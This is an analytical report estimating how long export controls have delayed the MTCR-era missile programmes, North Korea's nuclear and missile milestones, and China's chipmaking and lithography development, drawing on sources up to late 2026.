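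Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, take a position between these two. They credit the MTCR with helping to slow or stop several programmes, including Condor II and India's, but write that a state that wants advanced missiles and will pay for them "likely will succeed" unless suppliers add other rewards or punishments. They count 23 states with cruise missiles in 2021, compared with three in 1987. The increase shows how far the technology has spread, but it does not show that the rules failed, because many of those missiles may be too small for the strictest rules to cover.

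The evidence fits their view best. The MTCR succeeded mostly with countries whose leaders had other reasons to stop, and it failed with countries that felt threatened by a neighbour or a great power. Selection effects may hide other successes, as they do with nuclear sanctions. None of these authors estimates how many years the regime delayed determined buyers, and India's launcher is the only case here with dates good enough to attempt an estimate.

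Complete long-range missiles may be an exception. NTI writes that no country has sold missiles with a range above 600 kilometres since China's sale to Saudi Arabia, apart from American sales to Britain. North Korea's exports make this claim doubtful, but open sales of such missiles have at least been rare. Designs and parts have moved more easily. Spector describes one of Iran's newer missiles as probably derived from a North Korean one, which had Soviet origins.

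### The regime in 2025 and 2026

The MTCR works by consensus, which caused trouble long before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Italy blocked India's entry in 2015 over a dispute about two Italian marines whom India had charged with murder (Chaurasiya and Yadav, 2024, *India's Membership to the Missile Technology Control Regime*). India had voluntarily followed the group's guidelines since 2008, and it was admitted in 2016 after settling with Italy. SIPRI reported that by 2021 the members had failed three times to find a chair.

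After the invasion, the MTCR's members, Russia included, still held their annual meeting at Montreux in October 2022 and adopted a joint message for the regime's 35th anniversary. They met again in Rio de Janeiro in October 2023. But they have agreed on little since then. Their only change to the control list in April 2024 was to a technical note about iron alloys.

In 2025 the MTCR's members held no annual meeting because they could not agree on a chair, and they issued no public statements. The *Implementation Progress Report 2025* (2025), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), does not say which country was responsible. It also complains that nine EU states have long been waiting to join. In June 2026 SIPRI reported that Russia was vetoing new items on the control lists of the MTCR and two other groups. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* records that the four main export control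 groups still made small updates to their lists in 2025.

The consensus requirement prevents only formal changes to the rules. Each member issues its own export licences, so a member that cannot get a rule relaxed can reinterpret it, as the United States has done several times. It began proposing looser treatment for some drones in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). When the other members did not agree, the first Trump administration announced in July 2020 that it would treat large drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged in the less restricted category.

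The Biden administration kept that policy and, on 7 January 2025, in its last weeks, also gave officials more freedom to approve exports of some of the most restricted systems case by case (Wilson and Swope, 2025, *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*). CSIS notes that the change covered missiles as well as drones. However, the presumption of denial remained, and it is unclear whether officials have used the new freedom.

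In September 2025 the United States decided, mainly for commercial reasons, to judge drone exports as it does exports of fighter aircraft. An American official told Reuters (2025) that the change would make the country the leading supplier of drones "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that it could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

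CSIS welcomes the change and wants the United States to go much further. It argues that American restraint left the market to Turkey, Israel, South Korea and China, and notes that Ukraine was flying Turkish drones, not American ones, when Russia invaded. It adds that Iran and North Korea, both once targets of the MTCR, now supply missiles and drones to Russia, an MTCR member. This is a strong argument that refusing to sell drones no longer keeps buyers from getting them, but it is weaker for large ballistic missiles, which far fewer countries can make. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could help justify relaxing them for those missiles too.

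## North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes under isolation

North Korea is one of the world's poorest countries and has faced some of the tightest supplier restrictions ever imposed, yet SIPRI estimates that it had about 60 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Most of the restrictions came late, so this is a less clear failure of a supplier cartel than it appears. The UN first imposed an embargo in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test, so it could delay only what came afterwards. Before the test, the longest delay came from a deal in which North Korea froze its reactor programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors.

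### From Soviet training to sixty warheads

The Soviet Union trained several hundred North Korean students and researchers from the 1950s and built a research reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, in the 1960s. By the 1970s North Korea's specialists were ready to run a nuclear programme without outside help, according to *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises* (Hecker, 2010). Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, toured Yongbyon in January 2004, and his hosts let him hold a jar of plutonium to convince him that they could make a bomb.

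North Korea built its own reactor, which started up in 1986. Braun and Chyba (2004) report in *Proliferation Rings* that it was probably based on a 1950s British type described in the technical literature. The old design was good enough for making plutonium, and North Korea could also make the fuel itself, so suppliers had nothing essential to withhold.

Suppliers were not particularly alert either. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), a history by a retired CIA analyst, the CIA warned in April 1984 that the reactor could produce plutonium for weapons, but in October 1986 it still thought a mainly military purpose unlikely. In December 1985, two weeks after North Korea joined the NPT, the Soviet Union agreed to sell it four power reactors, but the deal later collapsed.

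| Date | North Korea's programme | Outside response |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Research reactor at Yongbyon | Soviet Union builds it; China refuses to share its bomb technology |
| Late 1970s | Buys Soviet-made Scud missiles from Egypt and copies them | |
| 1986 | Own reactor starts up | |
| 1989 | Begins separating plutonium | |
| 1994 | Freezes plutonium production in October | United States, South Korea and Japan promise two reactors |
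| 1998 | Fires a long-range rocket over Japan | |
| 2002–03 | Ends the freeze and leaves the NPT | United States and its allies stop oil shipments |
| 2006 | First nuclear test, in October | UN Resolution 1718 |
| 2009 | Second test; expels inspectors | UN tightens the embargo and sets up an expert panel |
| 2010 | Reveals an enrichment plant | |
| 2013–16 | Three more tests | Further UN resolutions |
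| 2017 | First intercontinental missile tests; probable thermonuclear test | UN bans most exports and the use of North Korean workers |
| 2024 | | Russia ends the UN panel |

Some estimates of North Korea's arsenal count assembled weapons, while others count how many its nuclear material could make. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimated that the country had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. SIPRI thinks North Korea had enough material for at least 90 by January 2026 but had assembled only about 60. The assembled total was 10 higher than a year earlier and 30 higher than in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026).

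These figures are very uncertain because nobody outside North Korea knows how much uranium it has enriched. Independent estimates published by SIPRI for the start of 2025 range from 330 to 1,860 kilograms. SIPRI believes only a few of the warheads are thermonuclear, and it knows of no public evidence of an operational warhead for an intercontinental missile.

The programme is still growing. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that North Korea is producing bomb material faster. The IAEA, which now relies mainly on satellite images, said in November 2026 that North Korea had again extended its first enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

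### What the 1994 freeze delayed

By early 1994 North Korea had a working reactor, a plant for separating plutonium and two much larger reactors under construction. That spring it began unloading fuel that, by Froscher's account, contained enough plutonium for four or five bombs. Alvarez (2020), an American official who negotiated at the site soon afterwards, puts the number at possibly five or six. The United States and North Korea came close to war before former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and arranged a halt to the nuclear programme.

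Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea shut down the reactor and the plutonium plant, stopped building the larger reactors, and left the fuel in storage under inspection. In exchange, it was to get two modern power reactors, and fuel oil until they were ready. The deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments on 14 November, according to *Did North Korea Cheat*, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

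North Korea then went back to the stored fuel. American visitors in January 2004 found the storage pond empty, and North Korean scientists told them they had processed all the fuel in six months. At the same pace, without the freeze, they would have finished by about 1995:

D(freeze) ≈ 2003 − 1995 = 8 years

This estimate is firmer than most because it compares the same fuel and plant at two dates, and the main difference between those dates is the agreement.

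The effect on the first test is less clear. In July 1991 American intelligence estimated that North Korea could have a plutonium device between 1993 and 1996. The first test came in 2006, 10 to 13 years later than that. The freeze accounts for about eight of those years. North Korea also took three years to test after processing the fuel, and the explosion was weak, so its engineers may still have had problems to solve.

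The freeze may not have delayed the first bomb. In November 1993 American intelligence judged it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two weapons. The State Department's analysts disagreed, and Hecker later estimated that North Korea had none in 2000.

The freeze probably had its largest effect on the number of bombs North Korea could build. Braun and Chyba calculated that the two unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for 30 to 50 weapons a year. Thomas Hubbard, a former ambassador who helped negotiate the deal, said that without it North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003 (Arms Control Association, *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*). Hecker gave a similar figure for 2010, when he thought North Korea actually had enough plutonium for four to eight weapons.

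A hundred is best treated as a maximum, because to get there North Korea would have had to finish two large reactors in the 1990s, while it was losing Soviet-bloc aid and natural disasters were wrecking its industry. But the damage to the programme outlasted the agreement. The visitors in 2004 found the larger Yongbyon reactor in extensive disrepair, and North Korea never finished it.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours negotiation, calls the freeze the best example of successful diplomacy with North Korea. The main objection is that North Korea pursued another route to a bomb. Braun and Chyba think that after signing, it sped up its small enrichment effort to replace the plutonium it had given up. It also kept developing missiles. Even so, the freeze delayed the plutonium route by eight years, by offering North Korea reactors rather than denying it technology.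 Earlier refusals to sell may have helped by making the offer more attractive, since North Korea had no other seller.

### The early refusals

China turned down Kim Il-sung's request for help with a bomb soon after its own first test in 1964. Nobody can say when North Korea would have had a bomb if China had agreed.

The delay to the reactor is easier to estimate. American satellites detected signs of construction in the early 1980s, so North Korea built it in about six years. India's CIRUS reactor, built with Canadian help, took five years from agreement to start-up, so building at home added little time once North Korea had begun. If a foreign supplier had been willing to start in 1975, when North Korea's specialists were probably ready, a reactor could have been running by 1980. Denial therefore delayed the reactor by between zero and six years. The upper figure assumes that North Korea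 wanted a reactor in 1975 and could have paid for it.

### Missiles for centrifuges

North Korea became a secondary supplier before it had tested a bomb. It developed the copied Scuds into a family of missiles and sold them to Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, Syria and Yemen. Neither North Korea nor its customers belonged to the MTCR at the time, so the sales broke no agreement. There is also strong evidence that North Korea built the reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

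Pakistan was North Korea's most important missile customer. When Washington pressed China over exports of its M-11 missile, Pakistan apparently turned to North Korea's Nodong, which could fly at least three times as far. Pakistan tested its version in April 1998. In return for the missile technology, A.Q. Khan's laboratory reportedly supplied North Korea with centrifuge designs and parts. If this account is right, limiting China's missile exports helped North Korea to enrich uranium.

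Iran's Shahab-3 missile is also based on the Nodong. Israeli sources claimed that Iran, too, helped North Korea with enrichment in return, but this is less well supported.

Braun and Chyba call such groups "proliferation rings", in which developing countries trade weapons technology to fill gaps in each other's programmes. They warned that fully developed rings would eventually make export controls "moot", because members would no longer need the established suppliers. They also expected this trade to save time. In 2002 the CIA thought that North Korea had begun its centrifuge programme in about 2000 and could have a plant fully working by the middle of the decade. That would have been about half the time other developing countries had needed.

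Events have not supported that part of their argument. Early in 2010 Hecker still believed that North Korea had never enriched uranium on an industrial scale. That November, North Korea showed him a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon. If the CIA was right about the starting date, the programme may have taken nearly ten years, about as long as Pakistan's. Many analysts suspect that there was an earlier secret plant, which would mean the programme took less time.

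Export controls may explain some of the difference. In about 2001 North Korea tried to buy parts for about 4,000 centrifuges. Its agents bought tubes from a German company, with papers naming a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the customer, but the authorities tracked the shipment and stopped it in Egypt. Khan's network also collapsed soon afterwards. The CIA's forecast assumed that the buying would continue, so it is a rough estimate of T(free sale). On that basis, the delay to enrichment was at most about five years. Braun and Chyba concede that the controls worked as designed in this case, but add that North Korea had already made a good deal of progress before anyone caught it.

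The nuclear ring shrank after Libya gave up its programme in 2003, but the missile ring lasted longer. Spector wrote in 2018 that North Korea and Iran were still secretly helping each other in ways that export controls could hardly reach.

### The UN embargo and the ways round it

Resolution 1718 banned the supply of nuclear and missile technology to North Korea, along with heavy weapons and luxury goods. Spector points out that the UN's missile embargo is stricter than the MTCR. The embargo prohibits all transfers of items on the MTCR's list, whereas MTCR members may still approve some. Later resolutions required states to inspect cargoes and restricted North Korean banks.

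In 2016 and 2017 the Security Council went further and tried to cut off North Korea's income. It banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood, capped oil imports, and told every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. These measures are closer to a siege than to a supplier cartel, because their purpose is to make the whole country poorer.

Chinese companies have been the most persistent intermediaries. Unnamed American officials said that one sold North Korea 20 tons of a chemical that helped it restart its plutonium plant in 2003. The United States was still imposing sanctions on Chinese firms in August and September 2017 for helping the weapons programmes.

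North Korea also earns money from its workers abroad. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that they brought the government $450–800 million in 2025. About 36,000 to 101,000 of them were working in at least 17 countries, mostly China and Russia, and the state kept 80 to 90 percent of their wages.

Hacking brings in more money. The UN's expert panel investigated suspected North Korean thefts of cryptocurrency worth about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from a single exchange, Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Controls on goods don't stop these thefts, because stealing cryptocurrency requires no export licence or port. The money helps the weapons programmes only if somebody will sell North Korea the parts, but it lets the country pay prices that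 tempt smugglers.

### Where the 2017 engines came from

North Korea's long-range missiles made slow progress for two decades. A rocket launched in 1998 failed to put a satellite into orbit, a second failed just after launch in July 2006, and the third stage of another failed in April 2009. Most tests of a newer, shorter-range missile also failed in 2016. In 2017, North Korea tested missiles with a much better engine, including two types with intercontinental range.

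That August, Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argued that North Korea could not have developed the engine so quickly. He thought it was a modified Soviet design and that smugglers had probably obtained it from Ukraine or Russia within the previous two years. Ukraine's government and the factory he had named denied his claim. American intelligence officials told reporters that North Korea could probably make such engines itself. Other analysts suggested that it had acquired the design, or a few examples, much earlier and had spent years learning to build them.

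Photographs support Elleman on the Soviet origin, but when and how the technology reached North Korea remains unproven. If he was right about the timing, controls had held the missile back for years until a single leak ended the delay. If the technology was already inside North Korea, as his critics argued, stricter controls in 2015 would have achieved little.

### Russia ends the UN panel

The UN panel set up in 2009 investigated sanctions violations and published its findings until Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. It closed at the end of April. The sanctions remain in force, and the Security Council's committee amended its list of sanctioned people and companies as recently as 13 November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

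Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to continue the work, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026). The team can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. A human rights group quoted in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) says that banned exports of coal and minerals have recovered without UN oversight and that the cargoes travel through China and Russia.

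Russia had voted for every UN sanctions resolution on North Korea, but it changed sides because it needed weapons for its war in Ukraine. North Korea has supplied shells and missiles since 2023 and sent troops in 2024. In its first report, in May 2025, the monitoring team said that Russia had in return provided air defence equipment and data that helped North Korea make its missiles more accurate. North Koreans are also building military drones in Russian factories, and the team says Russia disguises some workers as students.

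In October 2026 the EU sanctioned Russian entities that it accuses of contributing to North Korea's weapons programmes (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). Later that month the monitoring team's members and the EU called for continued enforcement. North Korea replied that sanctions would not work (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*).

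### Delay by milestone

The intercontinental missile is the hardest milestone to assess. In July 1998 an American commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea might be able to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to. If it had decided that year, it could have had the missile by 2003, but the first successful tests came 14 years later, in 2017. North Korea suspended long-range launches from 1999 to 2006 while it negotiated, which accounts for up to seven of those years. Supplier refusals, engineering failures and lack of money together account for the remaining seven or more. The commission was describing a worst case, so the true delay was probably shorter than 14 years.

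The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each took between three and eight years to go from a first nuclear test to a thermonuclear one. North Korea took eleven years, which by this rough comparison is three to eight years slower. That difference reflects all causes combined.

| Milestone | Reached | Delay from refusals | Delay from negotiated halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor for making plutonium | 1986 | 0–6 years | None |
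| Plutonium for about five bombs | 2003 | 0–6 years | About 8 years |
| First nuclear test | 2006 | 0–6 years | About 8 years |
| Enrichment plant | 2010 or earlier | 0–5 years | None |
| Intercontinental missile test | 2017 | 0–7 years | Up to 7 years |
| Probable thermonuclear test | 2017 | At most 8 years | Included in the 8 |

The zero to six years in each of the first three rows is a single delay, which began with the reactor and carried forward to the later milestones. All the estimates of delay from refusals to supply are judgements, and a few years at each milestone seems more likely than either extreme. The eight-year effect of the freeze on plutonium is much better established.

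The UN embargo may have limited the number of warheads more than it delayed any milestone, but there is little evidence for this. Hecker estimated that North Korea had enough fissile material for about 25 bombs in 2016, and SIPRI estimated that it had enough for at least 90 in 2026. North Korea made most of that material under the strictest sanctions, in plants it had already built.

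## China's chipmaking before and after controls tightened in 2018

Until 2018, export controls let suppliers sell China most of the chipmaking machines it wanted. Since then, the United States and a few allies have withheld the most advanced machines and, from 2022, the best AI chips. Few other targets allow a comparison of loose and tight controls on the same industry, but this comparison is imperfect because China also grew much richer and chipmaking became much harder over the same period. China may be more than a decade away from making the best chipmaking machines itself, but it is five years or more behind in making chips and only months behind in AI models.

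### An industry built with imported machines

Chipmakers measure progress by the smallest features they can print on a chip, and each step down in size counts as a new generation. In 2002 GAO used this measure to compare Chinese and American factories. The sizes below are in microns, or thousandths of a millimetre.

| Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 |
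| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

GAO concluded that the gap had shrunk from 7–10 years in 1986 to two years or less. The table roughly supports this. Chinese factories reached 0.35 micron four or five years after American ones, and 0.18 micron two or three years after. GAO's figure is lower partly because industry experts told its staff that operators could tune the newest Chinese factories to print finer features than they were designed for. The Defense Department, citing a study that used 1997 data, thought GAO had overstated China's progress, but GAO had collected its own data from the factories in 2001.

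Foreign companies brought most of the improvement. Five of China's eight newest large factories were joint ventures with firms such as Philips and NEC, and foreign investors owned the other three. The most advanced belonged to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Shanghai company founded in 2000 with international money and Taiwanese managers. This progress depended on imported equipment because Chinese equipment wasn't good enough for a modern factory. By 2002 China could make chips at least four generations ahead of the processor in America's new F-22 fighter, though defence experts told GAO that it still had trouble turning good parts into reliable weapons.

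In March 2001 a senior Commerce Department official told GAO that export controls were meant to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best factories. No regulation contained this aim, and the Commerce, Defense and State departments later denied that it was policy. But Commerce also conceded that it held some exports to that limit, and industry officials confirmed the practice. The controls still failed to preserve the gap, because American, Japanese and European companies had all sold China equipment that brought its factories within two generations of the leaders.

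The United States had approved many of these sales. Between 1997 and 2000 it granted 65 percent of licence applications for chipmaking equipment and refused less than 1 percent by value. The licences limited what buyers could make and for whom, but American officials had not checked on any chipmaking equipment in China for five years.

Suppliers refused China little during this period, so the period gives a rough idea of what free sales would have achieved. In about fifteen years, China came within about two years of the leader by importing modern chipmaking machines that it could not build itself.

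### How other sellers undid American refusals

The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, did nothing to keep China two generations behind in chipmaking. The United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. The common list covered equipment for features of about half a micron, but European, Japanese and American officials licensed tools at least two generations more advanced. Members did not tell one another about their sales of 97 percent of the electronics items on the list. Half of the changes they made to the relevant categories between 1997 and 2000 loosened controls, and only a third added new ones.

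Wassenaar also lacked a "no undercut" rule, so one member could sell what another had refused to export. In May 1998 the United States refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute a machine for making specialised chips used in missiles and satellites. A German company, Aixtron, sold the institute an equivalent machine. Washington protested formally to the German government, but the institute kept the machine.

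In 2001 SMIC ordered a machine from ETEC of California for making masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. When the US export licence was delayed, SMIC cancelled the order and bought from Micronic of Sweden. The Commerce Department later let SMIC buy a more advanced ETEC model. ETEC lost the original sale, while the control delayed SMIC by, at most, the time it took to change suppliers.

GAO's staff also found two controlled gases in use at a Beijing institute that the United States had barred from buying them. An official there said the gases came from European and Japanese companies, which GAO did not verify. They may instead have been smuggled, since the Commerce Department had charged a company with illegally exporting the same chemicals to China.

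American equipment makers, who wanted looser controls, told GAO that a Chinese factory could buy everything it needed outside the United States. The government could not easily contradict them because it had not completed a study of foreign availability since 1987.

### The controls from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Congress gave the president permanent authority to control exports. The first Trump administration used such powers mainly against particular companies, cutting off Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group, from American technology in 2019.

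In the most important refusal of 2019, the United States pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) photolithography machine to China. Photolithography machines use light to print patterns onto silicon, and the best ones use EUV light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Export controls have kept all of them out of China since, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). In 1998 a Chinese institute could replace an American machine with a German one, but China has no other supplier of EUV machines.

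China could still buy the previous type of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, shine the light through a thin layer of water to focus it better. They need more printing steps than EUV machines for the finest patterns, which leads to more defects (Lee 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

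| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2022 | United States restricts advanced AI chips, design software and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole |
| October 2023 | United States changes its performance limits for chips and requires licences for 43 more countries |
| September 2024 | Netherlands takes over licensing of two older immersion models |
| December 2024 | United States adds 24 types of equipment, software tools and the fast memory that AI chips need |
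| April–August 2025 | United States restricts Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows it again |
| January 2026 | United States opens the way to sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | United States restricts the renting of AI chips to Chinese companies |

Most of the American revisions responded to evasion. When the 2022 rules barred Nvidia's two best chips, Chinese firms bought slightly weaker versions that met the limits, so the United States changed the limits in 2023. The 43 countries included places where chip imports had risen suspiciously. Under the 2023 rules, the United States also claimed authority over advanced lithography machines made anywhere, however small their American content. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the analyst Gregory Allen, who observed that Chinese buyers look for loopholes every day, while the government updates the rules about once a year.

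The reversals of 2025 and 2026 had a different cause. The United States reportedly allowed sales of the H20 chip and some design software to China again in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. China supplies most of the world's gallium and germanium and can restrict their export, so it has more power to retaliate than India or Pakistan ever had.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau then introduced a new rule (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,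 with an exception for some American-owned buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November, but providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), so it is too early to measure the effect on Chinese AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis has already counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

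### A weaker coalition against a stronger target

Lind and Mastanduno think the chip controls will be harder to sustain than CoCom. CoCom's members all belonged to alliances against the Soviet Union, and trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10 percent of their total trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands faces no direct threat from China, and a former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to restrictions only "under significant duress". The suppliers also have no regular meeting like CoCom's in Paris. Washington negotiates with each government separately, so American rules have often taken effect before its partners' rules, and Chinese companies have stockpiled machines and chemicals in the meantime.

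They also argue that China makes much better use of foreign technology than the Soviet Union did. Chinese companies now supply about 80 percent of the world's exported solar cells and of its lithium-ion batteries, and they compete in foreign markets, which Soviet factories hardly did. This is a strong reason not to expect China to waste the technology it smuggles.

Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. In partial support, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that Chinese factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. But China had adopted a national plan in 2014 to lead in every part of the chip industry by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, so it would have pursued the goal anyway.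 Domestic makers had also won only 18 percent of the lithography market, mostly with older or less demanding machines.

The controls have probably led to Chinese-made lithography machines being developed sooner than they would have been without them. The state-backed toolmaker SMEE had been trying to build advanced DUV machines since 2002 and had a prototype of one older type by 2011, but chipmakers preferred ASML's machines while they could get them. The controls may therefore have brought forward a Chinese-made immersion machine, but they have delayed the chipmakers, who only wanted good machines and did not mind who made them.

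### How far behind Chinese chips are

Chip generations have names such as 7 nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer generation, but it no longer measures any particular feature. TSMC of Taiwan, the leading manufacturer, began making 7 nm chips in 2018. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC, so SMIC was about five years behind.

The refusal to sell EUV machines cannot explain that five-year gap, because TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with immersion machines, which SMIC also had. Other controls may explain some of the gap, but SMIC, a younger and smaller company, would probably have trailed TSMC anyway. SMIC narrowed the gap partly by hiring. Low and colleagues credit much of its progress to Liang Mong Song, an executive who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and the engineers he brought with him.

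EUV matters more for the next generation, 5 nm chips, which TSMC began making with it in 2020. SMIC has tried to make them with immersion machines, and sources disagree about how well it has done. Lind and Mastanduno write that it has produced 5 nm chips, but that only a low share of them are usable. Low and colleagues judged in June 2026 that this share was still too low to be viable, which puts SMIC at least six years behind TSMC.

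We can use these dates to estimate roughly how long the EUV refusal has delayed SMIC so far. If SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines and had stayed five years behind TSMC, as it was at 7 nm, it would have had viable 5 nm production in 2025. If it had been only two years behind, as Chinese factories were in 2002, it would have reached that point in 2022. By mid-2026 the refusal had therefore delayed viable 5 nm production by one to four years, and the delay was still growing.

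The lag is less obvious to customers. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced Chinese-made chip when it appeared in late 2025, performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship phone, according to a SemiAnalysis assessment that Lee cites.

### A forecast from ASML's history

Low and colleagues asked when China will have its own EUV machines in large-scale commercial use. They chose this milestone because a laboratory can produce EUV light, or even a few chips, long before a factory can rely on the machines. ASML shipped its first EUV test machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology for commercial production until 2019.

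Their method takes the time ASML and the chip industry needed to get from one event to another, and adds it to the date on which China reached the equivalent of the earlier event:

T(China) = start in China + (finish in the West − start in the West)

They apply it both to whole industries and to individual machines. "West" here includes Japan and Taiwan.

| Machine | Events matched at the start | Calculation | Forecast |
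|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, for 7 nm | First DUV research machine (1988); SMEE's founding (2002) | 2002 + (2018 − 1988) | 2032 |
| Immersion, for 7 nm | ASML's first commercial DUV machine (1991); SMEE's first of that type (2011) | 2011 + (2018 − 1991) | 2038 |
| Immersion, for 7 nm | ASML's 2007 technology; Chinese prototype (2025) | 2025 + (2015 − 2007) | 2033 |
| Immersion, for 7 nm | The same, counting to commercial 7 nm production | 2025 + (2018 − 2007) | 2036 |
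| EUV, for 5 nm | Research consortium (1997); China's industrial plan (2015) | 2015 + (2020 − 1997) | 2038 |
| EUV, for 5 nm | Research consortium (1997); serious Chinese effort (2021) | 2021 + (2020 − 1997) | 2044 |
| EUV, for 5 nm | ASML's 2008 test machine; Chinese prototype (2025) | 2025 + (2020 − 2008) | 2037 |
| EUV, for 5 nm | ASML's 2006 test machine; Chinese prototype (2025) | 2025 + (2020 − 2006) | 2039 |

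They use these results to suggest initial estimates of the mid-2030s for immersion machines and the late 2030s for EUV. They call these dates base rates, which a forecaster should then adjust.

All eight calculations rest on essentially one company's experience, and the choice of starting event moves the industry-level forecast for both machines by six years. The immersion dates may also be too late. Nobody needed 7 nm chips in 1991 or 2007, and ASML spent much of the time before 2018 serving the generations in between, while China can aim directly at a machine it knows is possible.

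Low and colleagues list several other advantages China has. Its engineers know which approaches failed, such as ASML's early use of xenon to produce EUV light. They can take apart imported machines, buy second-hand parts and hire former ASML employees. People in the Chinese EUV project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without such recruits. The state's main chip fund has about $48 billion to invest in its latest phase. AI systems may also help, although many experiments still have to be done in a laboratory.

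Other considerations point to later dates. ASML could rely on suppliers that were already among the world's best, such as Zeiss for optics. China has few equivalents, and its companies hold less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive chemicals that advanced DUV machines need. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, so one weak supplier can hold up the rest. Toolmakers also need chipmakers to test their machines on real production lines, which lose output if the machines are inferior.

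### The Chinese scanners of 2026

On 27 July 2026, less than six weeks after the forecast, the technology news site The Information reported that China had started producing its own immersion lithography machines, also known as scanners. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented this as an embarrassment for Low and colleagues. ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent.

The maker of China's 28nm DUV lithography machine is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that took in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. By 30 July it had delivered its first five machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). It plans to make about 20 in 2027. ASML supplies roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year.

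The report contradicts the forecast much less than the headline suggests. Chipmakers are testing the five machines, not using them for volume production, and nobody has published the machines' printing speed or accuracy. Tom's Hardware adds that many critical components still come from Japan, so further controls could interrupt production. Low and colleagues had already allowed for a Chinese prototype in 2025 and a target of mass production in 2027.

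They expected China's 2027 machine to resemble one that ASML introduced in 2009. If China had such a machine in 2026, their method of adding the six to nine years ASML took after that stage gives 2032–35, one year earlier than they first forecast. Twenty working machines in 2027 would be better evidence of a faster pace, especially if SMIC used them to make chips for sale.

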